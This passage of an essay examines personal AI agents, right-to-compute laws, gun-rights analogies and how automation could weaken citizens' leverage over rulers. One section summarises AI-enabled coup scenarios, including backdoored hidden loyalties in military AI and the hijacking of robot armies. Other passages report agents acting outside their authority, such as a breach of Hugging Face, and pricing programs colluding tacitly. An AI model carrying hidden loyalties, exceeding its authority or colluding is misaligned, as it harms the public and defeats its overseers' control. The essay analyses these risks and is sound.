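Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* described the bills' timing as convenient, since they appeared just as some of the world's biggest companies were racing to build data centres. The wording gives critics some support, because Montana's definition covers both a laptop and a warehouse full of servers. ALEC's model bill would also protect data centre infrastructure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The bills also have roots in the cryptocurrency business.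 Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored Montana's Act, had already won a law in 2023 to protect cryptocurrency mining, which uses large numbers of computers.

Supporters reply that the laws also protect small developers and ordinary users. Ammon told Pluribus News that he feared a future in which "three giant companies" controlled AI, and he thought federal rules would favour big firms over startups. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes such laws, makes the fullest case in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). He says that governments could still regulate if they justified the rules, and that fraud and harassment would remain illegal. He particularly objects to rules that apply to a model because of the computing power it used, regardless of how people use it.

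Barkley also recommends the laws as a way for states to attract data centres, which lends some support to the critics. Data centre owners would probably benefit first, because they regularly need local government permits and can afford to sue, while few officials are trying to take away people's laptops. But if a state began to license AI models that people run at home, the same law would give those people a real defence.

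### Could a robot count as "arms"?

Gun-rights law might protect some AI without any new statute. *The Right to Bear (Robotic) Arms* (Terzian, 2013) rejects the view that the Second Amendment covers only weapons people can carry by hand. Terzian thought robotic weapons were not yet "arms" but saw no legal obstacle to their becoming so. In *Caetano v. Massachusetts* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a state court could not exclude stun guns from the amendment merely because they did not exist in 1791, which makes it harder to exclude robotic weapons on that ground.

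In *Everything Is Not Terminator AI and Autonomous Weapons Under the Second Amendment*, Weaver (2022) expects consumers to get autonomous weapons eventually, because many products on the civilian gun market derive from military designs. He imagines home security systems that identify an intruder before using force, and drones that guard a person outdoors.

Most personal agents, such as those that claim benefits or bargain over rent, would not be weapons in the Supreme Court's sense, which covers things people customarily use to attack or defend. Terzian's second argument suits them better. In *Ezell v. City of Chicago* (2011), a federal appeals court blocked a ban on firing ranges because a right to own a gun implies a right to practise with it. Terzian argues that the Second Amendment similarly implies a right to employ a bodyguard, human or robot. To extend that right to personal agents,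 a court would still have to accept that guarding someone's bank account is like guarding his body. Even then, states could presumably license artificial bodyguards as they do human ones.

Katherine Boyle makes a much broader claim in the essay that calls arms the one technology the amendments name. She writes that Americans believe they may use technology for "personal expression, leverage, and if necessary, force". She admits that the Constitution does not codify a general right to technology, so her claim is about national character more than law. As a legal argument it would be weak, because naming one technology suggests that the others were left out. Boyle works for a16z, a firm that invests in technology companies, which would gain from such a right.

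### A right to own and a right to receive

The Second Amendment restricts what governments may do to gun owners, but it does not entitle anyone to a gun. Right-to-compute laws work the same way, so Montana's Act does not help people who can't afford a good agent.

American law gives people a right to be provided with some things. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963), states have had to provide a lawyer to anyone who faces a serious criminal charge and cannot pay for one. This is a better precedent than the right to bear arms for Zuckerberg's thought experiment about superintelligent lawyers, which depends on everyone having such a lawyer.

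An entitlement has to specify how good the agent must be. If ten million people in a country couldn't afford an agent, giving each of them a basic one at $20 a month would cost $2.4 billion a year. Giving them the $200-a-month agents that wealthier people might use would cost $24 billion. A state that guarantees a service without funding it adequately can end up providing it badly, as overworked public defenders show.

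Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, finds support for both kinds of right in the work of the philosopher John Locke. Locke held that people acquire property by mixing their labour with it. Frazier argues that an agent someone has adapted to her own files, values and goals is partly the product of her labour, so the government should need a stronger reason to interfere with it. Locke also thought that nobody should take more than he could use before it spoiled. From this, Frazier infers that the government has a role in keeping access to AI broad, and he worries about single firms controlling scarce computing power.

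Those two rights could conflict. If a Montana county made a data centre reserve 5 percent of its capacity for residents' agents, the rule would restrict how the owner used its own computers. The owner could use the Right to Compute Act to challenge a rule meant to give more people an agent. A right to receive an agent also makes its holders dependent on the government, because a government that pays for everyone's agent can decide what the agent may do.

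### Limits from gun law

Gun law lets governments disarm some people. *Heller* left in place the long-standing bans on gun ownership by felons and the mentally ill. In June 2026 the Court limited that power in *United States v. Hemani*. It ruled unanimously that the government could not automatically disarm a Texan who used marijuana a few times a week and kept a handgun at home, as CBS News' *Supreme Court sides with Texas man* reports. Neil Gorsuch wrote that a broad power to label groups dangerous might "quickly swallow" the Second Amendment. Prosecutors may still bring a case if they can prove a particular user is dangerous.

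By analogy, a state could take agents away from people convicted of online fraud, but would need evidence before it excluded a whole category of people. Losing an agent might be a far harsher penalty than losing a gun, though, if people came to need agents to deal with their bank or the benefits office. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), when it struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Courts would probably prefer narrower orders, such as one forbidding a man under a restraining order from using an agent to find his former partner. The company providing the agent could enforce that order through his account, but it would be hard to enforce if he ran the model at home.

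Under *Heller*, governments may also ban "dangerous and unusual" weapons. Since 1986 federal law has stopped civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns, which has kept them rare enough to count as unusual. A state might try to ban agents that can break into computer networks on the same grounds. But an ability that only one model has this year could be common in free models the next, and judges would then have to decide whether a dangerous agent had gained protection because it was widely used.

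The closest parallel to a model's weights may be the kits people use to assemble untraceable "ghost guns" at home. The Supreme Court has upheld strict federal rules for those kits, as WSOC-TV's *Supreme Court sides with a Texas man* notes, though it was interpreting a statute, not the Second Amendment. The rules require serial numbers and background checks. Right-to-compute laws make it harder for a state to impose similar checks on people who download weights.

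*Wolford* raises the more ordinary problem of who has to ask permission. Under the common law, anyone may walk into a shop unless the owner objects, but Hawaii required people with guns to get consent first. Websites will need a similar rule for agents. If an agent may use any public site until the owner objects, it can compare prices and file complaints almost anywhere, but if it needs consent first, a company can keep it out by doing nothing. Even after *Wolford*, a shopkeeper may ban guns with a sign, so a right modelled on gun law would let a company turn away its customers' agents.

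## What happens to citizens' bargaining power when machines can replace soldiers?

A legal right to an AI agent protects people only while the government obeys its courts. Governments have practical reasons to obey, because they depend on millions of people who could refuse to work, pay taxes, staff offices or serve as soldiers. Some researchers expect AI to end that dependence. Citizens would then need another source of leverage, and personal agents are one candidate.

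### The argument from automation

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until the past two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. Democracy spread at about the same time as factories and mass armies. People who worry about automation think rulers shared power then because they needed ordinary people's work and military service, or feared a revolt. They expect that once machines do most of the work and the fighting, rulers will gain little from sharing power, and other people will have few ways to force them to.

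*Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, finds mixed evidence for the historical part of this argument. The economic evidence is the strongest. Landowners had much to fear from poor voters, who could divide up their fields. Factory owners have less to fear because a factory is harder to divide and they can often move their money abroad, which limits how heavily voters can tax them. They also gain when taxes pay for schools, because they need educated workers. Richer countries are much more likely to be democracies, though researchers disagree about whether wealth leads to democracy or democracy to wealth.

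Automation could undo these changes. People without jobs might live on welfare and vote for larger payments, while the owners of data centres would have little use for educated workers. Data centres, like oil wells, are also hard to move, so their owners have more reason to fear voters.

The military evidence is narrower, since conscription coincided with wider voting rights only in wartime. Von Knebel also doubts that fear of armed citizens did much to spread democracy, because countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic. But he limited his review to changes that rulers began or helped along, which leaves out revolutions. One of his own examples, the prime minister Earl Grey, reportedly introduced Britain's electoral reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution", which suggests that he feared the crowd whether or not it had guns.

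*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes what governments might no longer need from people. AI companies' profits could replace wages as the main source of tax. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace many police and soldiers. AI could draft and interpret laws, which human officials and judges now apply with some discretion. Such a government would resemble a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income such as oil money, needs little tax from its people, and can buy the loyalty of its army and richest families.

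Oil states are probably the best evidence on what happens when rulers stop needing workers. Von Knebel thinks automated autocracies could be very stable if, like the Gulf monarchies, they provided services that kept people content. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, and British conscripts kept the vote after they handed back their rifles. The argument from automation is therefore better at explaining why dictatorships might never democratize than why established democracies would collapse. Still, one study that von Knebel cites found that once a democracy begins to decline, it has only about a one in five chance of avoiding breakdown. The comparison with oil is also limited because oil states still need people to do police work, which AI can do.

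### When an army cannot refuse

Automation could weaken citizens even if it made the army no stronger. In the earlier illustration, the revolt's chance of success rose from 50 to 75 percent when half of the 10,000 soldiers changed sides. Suppose the ruler replaces 9,000 of those soldiers with machines that fight just as well. If half of the remaining 1,000 soldiers change sides, the chance rises only to 52.5 percent.

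In December 2024, reluctant soldiers failed to clear South Korea's parliament before lawmakers could vote, but machines might have succeeded. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 essay, points out that rulers have long recruited police from a different ethnic group than the population being policed, so that some resentment would make brutality easier. Autonomous weapons would give any government a force that has no ties to the population and is hard to bribe.

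The same technology could help people overthrow an elected government. A traditional plotter needs officers, soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them can expose or desert him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that need. A head of state could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A developer could hide a loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state, so that much of an army changed sides at once. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive doing this with a few trusted researchers and unrestricted access to the firm's next model. Foreign governments might also try to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that someone who hacks a robot army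 can take it over as well as disable it.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and these scenarios assume machines much more capable than armies now have. Human soldiers are also an unreliable safeguard, since they have carried out nearly every military coup in history. Machines that refused illegal orders could be safer than ambitious generals. Davidson and his colleagues propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons, so that someone might still disobey an order.

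### How far armies had automated by late 2026

The United States has announced far more automation than it has carried out. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that it needs authority from Congress. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its existing autonomous warfare group for fiscal year 2027, according to The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). That is about 240 times the $226 million the group had the year before.

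An official at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that Hegseth wants to send machines "in the place of manpower", as CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives* reports. The team setting up the new command calls its work Project Agincourt, after the battle that English longbowmen won in 1415. The name is odd for a project meant to replace soldiers with machines, because English longbow armies relied on thousands of trained commoners.

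For the American military, machines that choose their own targets were still mostly in the future in July 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* describes highly automated missile defences as already in use, while the Pentagon was rewriting its policy on AI weapons that can kill. Oversight of the Pentagon's AI projects was thin. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the more than 300 projects. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts.

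Ukraine has gone further because it is short of soldiers and losing them daily. Its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that ground robots completed more than 9,000 supply and evacuation missions in March 2026, and that he wanted robots to do all frontline logistics. A robot carries 200 to 600 kilograms, compared with about 20 for a soldier. The Russian site Gazeta.ru, citing Defense News and The Independent, reported that Ukraine planned to order 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026 and that some assault brigades hoped to replace about 30 percent of their infantry with robots.

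Robots have so far replaced porters and drivers more than riflemen, but humans no longer make every decision to use force. The Independent (Uganda)'s *Rise of the AI soldiers* (2026) reports that some drones in Ukraine assess targets and fire by themselves when Russian jamming makes remote control impossible. This contradicts the claim in Chip.pl's *Wojna robotów to już nie science-fiction. AI wchodzi na poligon* (2026) that a human always makes the final decision. *Rise of the AI soldiers* also reports that an American company sent two humanoid robots to Ukraine in February, at first to support reconnaissance.

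Ukraine and Russia still need huge numbers of soldiers, so their soldiers could stop a war by refusing to fight. But automated supply already removes some of that power. An army can't fight for long if its drivers refuse to bring ammunition, and robots are taking over the drivers' work first.

### Can rulers do without consent?

One reply to *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* rejects the idea that robots could make popular support unnecessary. It argues that the hard part of an occupation is convincing people that the government is legitimate. People who hate the government can sabotage a modern economy, and no practical number of robots could protect every mine and power line from them. The government would have to win them over, kill them or drive them out.

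The essay's defenders answer that a ruler with robot workers would need the mines but not the miners. The disagreement is then about whether he would be willing to kill or expel the people who live near the mines. Colonial history suggests he might be. Some settlers objected to killing the Herero because they wanted them as workers, and automation would remove even that objection. But a ruler who attacks his own citizens also attacks the families of his engineers and officials. As long as he needs engineers and officials, mass violence at home carries a risk that it did not carry on a distant frontier.

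In *Democracy and Robots*, Gartzke expects automation to make conquest and repression easier, and even to bring back colonial rule. He makes an exception for knowledge work. Soldiers can seize an oil field, but they can't easily force a scientist to have good ideas, so a government that depends on scientists has to reward them. This exception would protect fewer people than it seems to, because an AI company may need only a few thousand exceptional engineers. It disappears if AI takes over research.

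Another, more hopeful reply to the Rifleman essay compares skilled drone pilots to the infantry of ancient Athens, who were numerous, hard to replace and able to organise. If wars depend on such people, governments will have to keep them loyal. But drones that aim themselves when someone jams their radio links need fewer skilled pilots, so pilots could lose this bargaining power.

Dictators also have problems that robots would not obviously solve. Their subordinates flatter them and hide bad news, they have to delegate power to people who may betray them, and they eventually die. Von Knebel thinks AI could solve the first problem by processing information that once overwhelmed central planners. It might, but officials who fear the ruler can also feed false figures to a computer. Even a regime that eventually fails can do terrible harm first.

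### What personal agents could replace

Personal agents would be most useful where courts and elections still work, because they would make existing rights easier to exercise. They are much less promising as a substitute for the power to refuse work or military service, because nearly everything an agent could do for a citizen depends on someone else, often the government.

An agent could detect abuse by reading every contract a city signs, or by comparing thousands of rejected benefit claims for signs of bias. But it needs access to the records, and governments hide the worst abuses. Even the Government Accountability Office, which has a legal right to information from federal agencies, looked at only 10 of the Pentagon's AI projects. Someone also has to act on what the agent finds, whether a judge, an editor or a large number of voters.

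Legal defence works only if a court will hear the case and the government will accept the result. The tenants around Kendal kept their farms only because royal judges ruled for them. If judges are afraid of the ruler, even a brilliant lawyer can't do much. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that AI could make the law too complicated for people to deal with directly. People would then need an agent just to use the rights they already have.

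Agents could help more with strikes and protests, where nobody wants to go first. They could collect pledges that take effect only when enough people have signed (about 21,400 in the earlier illustration), so that nobody risks marching with only a handful of others. The agents would need a network that still works when the government shuts down the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026. They would also need to keep the pledges secret and check that the signatories are real people and not police. These needs conflict, because a reliable identity check creates a list of signatories that the police would want.

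To succeed, a strike also has to stop work that someone needs. Suppose workers' wages and spending supply 80 percent of a government's revenue. A strike by half of them costs the government up to 40 percent of its revenue. If automation cuts the workers' share to 10 percent, the same strike costs it up to 5 percent. Agents might make the strike almost effortless to organise, but the government would still lose only one-eighth as much revenue as before.

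Cyber defence would let people protect their money, messages and devices, but their agents would need electricity, hardware without hidden weaknesses, regular updates and a model not much weaker than the attacker's. Good defence keeps officials out of people's affairs but can't force them to hold an election. Cyberattacks might put enough pressure on them to do so. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that individual hackers and saboteurs could still disrupt large systems after mass protest has lost its force. The paper accepts that military networks may prove easier to defend than to attack, which would leave mainly civilian systems exposed. Shutting down civilian systems such as hospitals and power stations would hurt the hackers' neighbours more than the ruler.

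To use physical force, an agent needs drones or robots, ammunition, spare parts and a place to store them. A government can seize all of these or block their sale. Von Knebel cites a 2022 forecast that fully autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside governments within two decades. He thinks rulers might then have reason to grant rights to appease their citizens, but he notes that the weapons would also reach people who want to do harm. They would probably spread unevenly too. According to Gazeta.ru, a Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun costs about $50,000, far more than a rifle. Someone with $5 million could buy a hundred of them, and would then resemble the Earl of Warwick more than a militiaman.

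## How does an AI agent differ from a rifle?

The history of armed citizens is useful for thinking about AI only if the seventh premise is true and personal agents resemble weapons in the respects that matter. Unlike a rifle, an agent makes choices, usually runs on a company's computers and can be copied, and some of the harm it might do has no obvious limit. Supporters of the comparison can answer each of these objections, but some answers are much better than others.

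### Agents make choices

A rifle's owner decides where to point it, but an agent sent to negotiate a lower rent has to decide for itself what to offer, what to reveal and when to settle. Its nearest precedents are therefore armed servants. A retainer might desert his lord, and the guards who lived closest to emperors and sultans could replace their rulers.

Augustus created the Praetorian Guard in 27 BC to protect the emperor. In AD 41 some of its officers killed Caligula. While the Senate discussed what to do next, guardsmen made Caligula's uncle Claudius emperor, and he paid them 15,000 sesterces each.

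The worst case came in 193, and *Roman History* (1927 translation) by Cassius Dio, a senator in Rome at the time, describes it. The new emperor, Pertinax, promised the guards 12,000 sesterces each, but he also spoke of putting things right, which they took as a threat to their privileges. After 87 days, about 200 of them entered the palace with drawn swords. Pertinax had other troops who could probably have saved him, but nobody barred the way, and palace servants who also hated him had opened every door. The guards killed him and auctioned the empire at their camp, where Didius Julianus outbid a rival's 20,000 sesterces per soldier with an offer of 25,000. Herodian, in book 2 of his history, blamed the Guard's later revolts on the failure to stop or punish it.

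Medieval sultans of Egypt bought boys, many of them Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and then freed them. The Arabic word for such a soldier, *mamluk*, means "owned". Mamluks had no relatives in Egypt, so a sultan could expect them to depend on him alone. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub relied on them heavily. After he died in 1249, his son Turanshah promoted his own followers over the mamluks, who killed him in May 1250. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

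Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, found that Muslim and western European rulers reigned for similar lengths of time in the eighth century, but that European rulers later reigned longer than Muslim ones. They link this to how rulers recruited soldiers. European kings had to bargain with local lords for men. Sultans with mamluk armies did not, so local notables had less influence over them, they argue. Buying soldiers weakened the sultan's subjects but did not make his own position secure. Customs of succession also differed, so armies may not be the whole explanation for the gap in reigns.

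Ottoman sultans filled the Janissary corps with boys they took from Christian villages, mainly in the Balkans. By the seventeenth century many Janissaries had families and trades, and they fought any reform that threatened their position. They deposed Osman II after he planned a new army to replace them, and helped overthrow Mustafa II in 1703 and Selim III in 1807. Mahmud II secured the loyalty of his artillery before he challenged them. In June 1826 he used it to shell their barracks in Constantinople, abolished the corps, and had thousands of its men killed.

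The best reply is that AI agents need not share the interests that drove these soldiers. An agent isn't paid and has no sons to promote, and its developer can test it thousands of times before anyone relies on it. An agent could even be safer than a rifle, because it could refuse to help its owner rob a neighbour. But testing has not made agents reliable. In several incidents in 2026, developers' agents acted outside their authority. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions one in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

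A disloyal servant is mainly a problem for his master. But agents built on the same model share its flaws, so if ten million people use them, one bad update could turn them all against their owners on the same day. In this respect they are more like a single corps of guards than ten million separate servants.

### Agents depend on a supplier

A rifle made in 1900 still fires if its owner can find cartridges, even if the manufacturer closed long ago. Most agents stop working when the company that runs them turns off its servers or closes the user's account.

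The usual reply is that people can download *open-weight* models and run them on computers they control. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the original developer cannot change or withdraw such a model once people are using it. These models are also fairly close to the best. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the strongest open models had lagged the strongest closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of overall ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

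Other measurements show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag is closer to eight months. In cyberattack skills, AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, judged the same model "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

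A lag of several months would matter little to someone disputing a phone bill, but it could matter a great deal to someone defending a computer against an attacker with the newest model. The strongest open models are also too large for most home computers. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less, so a truly independent agent could be about a year behind.

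People who own open models still depend on a supplier, because someone has to train the next one. If companies stopped publishing weights for eight months while closed models kept improving at the same rate, everyone's downloaded agent would still run, but it would go from four months behind the closed models to twelve. A legal right to own an agent would not require any company to publish a new one.

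Agents also involve a trade-off between loyalty to their owners and safety, and nobody has yet built one that avoids it. A company can build refusals into a closed agent and cut off users who misuse it, but it can use the same controls against its critics. The owner of an open model is free of those controls, but AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

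### Agents can be copied

Two million rifles need two million people to fire them, and those people may refuse, whereas one person who can pay for enough computing power can run two million agents alone. *Agentic Inequality* calls this ability to direct many agents at once *scalable delegation* and compares it to managing a workforce.

Suppose a million people have one agent each, and one owner opposes them with two million equally good agents. By the rough formula for revolts, the people have a 1/(1 + 2), or 33 percent, chance of winning if they all take part. If only one in ten does, the chance falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 2), or about 5 percent. At $20 a month each, the owner's agents cost $480 million a year. An army of two million soldiers at $30,000 each would cost $60 billion, and some of the soldiers might change sides.

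The owner also doesn't have to fight everyone at once. He could assign 1,000 agents to each of 2,000 people, then move on to the next 2,000. If each round took a day, he could deal with all one million people in 500 days. To stop him, the others would have to notice what was happening to the first few thousand and decide to help them.

One reply is that copies of an agent don't all come up with different ideas. *Agentic Inequality* reports research in which very similar agents increasingly duplicated each other's work, so extra copies added little. Suppose the owner's first 500,000 agents count in full and the other 1.5 million count for a tenth each, giving him the equivalent of 650,000. If the citizens' agents keep their full value because they have different information, the citizens' chance rises from 33 to 61 percent when everyone takes part, but is only 13 percent when one in ten does.

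This reply is weaker if most citizens use the same few models, because their agents would be similar too. A rich owner can also buy variety by giving his agents different models, tools and instructions. *Agentic Inequality* cites research in which mixed groups of agents could outperform larger groups of similar ones.

A better reply is that many institutions count people, whatever technology those people use. Someone who owns two million agents still has one vote. A landlord with a thousand agents may find better arguments, but a judge can limit both sides to filings of the same length. This protection depends on the rules that enforce it. A town that invites comments online without checking who sent them could receive two million from one man.

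### Some harms may have no limit

A gunman can kill many people, but he has to aim at them, he runs out of ammunition and someone eventually stops him. AI might help a small group make weapons without those limits, such as an engineered disease. A technology is *offence-dominant* if attacking with it is cheaper or easier than defending against it. If AI makes offence-dominant weapons available, the argument for arming everyone may instead support arming almost no one.

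The essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* makes the case for central control, though its author presents it as a question. Its main premises are these:

1. Advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap.
2. Nobody will be able to defend against all of them at a reasonable cost. An attacker can choose the least protected target, or start two epidemics at once, while a defender has to prepare for everything.
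3. Deterrence fails when there are many owners, because some of them will be irrational or won't care about retaliation.
4. The cost of training powerful AI keeps falling, so controls have to come before the technology spreads.

The conclusion is that a central authority, probably the United States and China acting together, should get the strongest AI first and keep its dangerous abilities from everyone else.

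Under this plan, ordinary people could still use AI after the authority had removed or restricted those abilities. The essay suggests they might live well even if a handful of people held all the power, because AI could make society so rich that a ruler with only slight concern for others could keep everyone in comfort while giving up little of his own wealth. Kind rulers could also threaten to use their own weapons if cruel ones tried to push them aside.

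A commenter on the essay reaches the opposite conclusion from different premises. In their view, small groups may become able to hurt a state but never to defeat one, because diseases work slowly and drones can stop other drones. The commenter also thinks many powerful people want to dominate others more than they want to help them. They argue that rulers have always found ordinary people useful but treated them decently only once they were dangerous, as when a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. On this view, cheap offensive weapons are good for the public. The commenter cites North Korea as a warning, because its people have nothing to deter a government whose nuclear weapons deter other states.

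The commenter's history is too simple. Pikes and longbows had already made commoners dangerous to knights, and China's emperors ruled for centuries after their subjects invented gunpowder. But the objection to relying on kind rulers is strong. Comfort that depends on one person's goodwill can end when that person dies or has a change of mind, and people with no power of their own could do nothing about it.

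A rough calculation shows why the second premise matters most. Suppose one owner in a million would use such a weapon in a given year. With a million owners, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. If an attack killed ten people, a society could survive it and might accept it in exchange for a way to restrain its rulers. If an attack could kill most of humanity, no amount of liberty would make up for it. Central control would greatly delay the danger but not remove it. If two governments each had a 1 percent chance of using the weapon each year, the chance of at least one attack would reach the same 63 percent after 50 years.

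The evidence so far is mostly about cyberattacks, which are less deadly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attackers' advantage came from a delay that Firefox's developers could shorten, so it wasn't inherent in the technology. Defenders can use the same models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

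Wide access is therefore easier to defend for cyber tools than for biological weapons, where the second premise is much more plausible. Cyberattacks can still escalate if victims retaliate against the wrong people, as feuding families sometimes did. A government could restrict the help agents give with pathogens and let people use them for nearly everything else. The commenter would probably reply that a ruler has no reason to fear the owner of an agent without dangerous abilities. That may be right, but a home-made pathogen would be a poor way to threaten a ruler because it would kill his subjects before it harmed him.

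### Agents can organise people

Unlike a rifle, an AI agent may help its owner find people to fight beside. That could be useful, since armed people have often failed because they could not act together.

Romans had weapons but little organisation when they rebelled against the emperor Julianus in 193. According to Cassius Dio, a crowd seized arms and gathered in the Circus, the city's racecourse. They stayed there for a night and a day without food or drink, shouting for the army in Syria to rescue them, then went home exhausted. Agents could have found them food, arranged shifts and carried messages to other parts of the city, but could not have given them legions. Septimius Severus, the general who removed Julianus two months later, had an army from the Danube.

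Conspirators would benefit too, because they would need fewer people who might expose them. If each of 20 plotters has a hypothetical 5 percent chance of betraying the others, the chance that nobody does is about 36 percent (0.95^20). If agents do most of the work and only three people need to know, the chance rises to about 86 percent. Some agents might also cooperate against the public without any human plot. *Agentic Inequality* cites research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above competitive levels without an explicit agreement.

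Conspirators would probably gain more from AI agents than protesters would, because a protest still needs thousands of people to take a risk in person after their agents have planned it. Agents could help citizens more with lawful campaigns, such as tenants comparing rents and negotiating together, because the participants risk much less.

### Do agents narrow differences in skill and wealth?

A good shot with a cheap rifle could beat a poor shot with an expensive one. With agents, the owner's skill may matter less and the quality of the model more. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this among 69 of the AI company's employees. Each employee told Anthropic's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without further human help. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them everyone had Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person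 was equally likely to get Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

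The people who lost money mostly didn't notice. Participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to how often items sold or to prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. So users gained an advantage from a better model but little from skill at haggling.

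This was a small experiment among colleagues trading spare belongings, and a landlord's agent might behave very differently. Anthropic sells the stronger model and may benefit from the result, though the finding that its weaker model costs users money also reflects poorly on the company. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists this experiment among several early studies in which the weaker agent predictably lost.

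Proposed remedies include a basic agent for everyone and credentials that would let people deal only with agents of similar ability. Credentials could work for two people trading a bicycle, but they would help less against the only employer in town, who could refuse to use a weaker agent.

Agents may still narrow other gaps. Many people now face a bank or benefits office without help, so even a mediocre agent could win them money they would otherwise never claim. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* expects agents to weaken the power that online platforms have over their users, and leaves open whether unequal agents would be worse than present inequalities. *Agentic Inequality* points to studies in which AI tools helped inexperienced workers most, but those workers used the tools themselves, and the same may not hold when agents do the whole job. The paper expects most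 people to get basic agents while the rich stay ahead in the most valuable uses, which seems the most likely outcome. A basic agent would then help people most with forms and claims, where nobody is competing with them, and least in a negotiation against someone with a better agent.

### What carries over from weapons

Despite these differences, agents still have the supply problem that Metacom's men had with gunpowder. Gunpowder was easier to stockpile than computing power, since a barrel kept dry could last for years. A downloaded model also lasts, but it loses value each time an opponent gets a newer one.

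People with agents would also have to act together, as people with weapons did. The Athenian rowers at Samos were already together, but owners of personal agents may never meet. A company could treat each of them a little unfairly, and each might think he was the only one affected, especially if he couldn't tell that his agent was losing.

People without an agent would be vulnerable to everyone who had one, much as the San and the Yuki were vulnerable to settlers with guns. *Agentic Inequality* points out that even where agents are available, some people may be unable to use one because of money, language or inexperience with computers. Others will refuse on principle. People with the fewest alternatives may depend on their agents most, so a service failure that only annoys a rich person could cause a poor person to lose their benefits.
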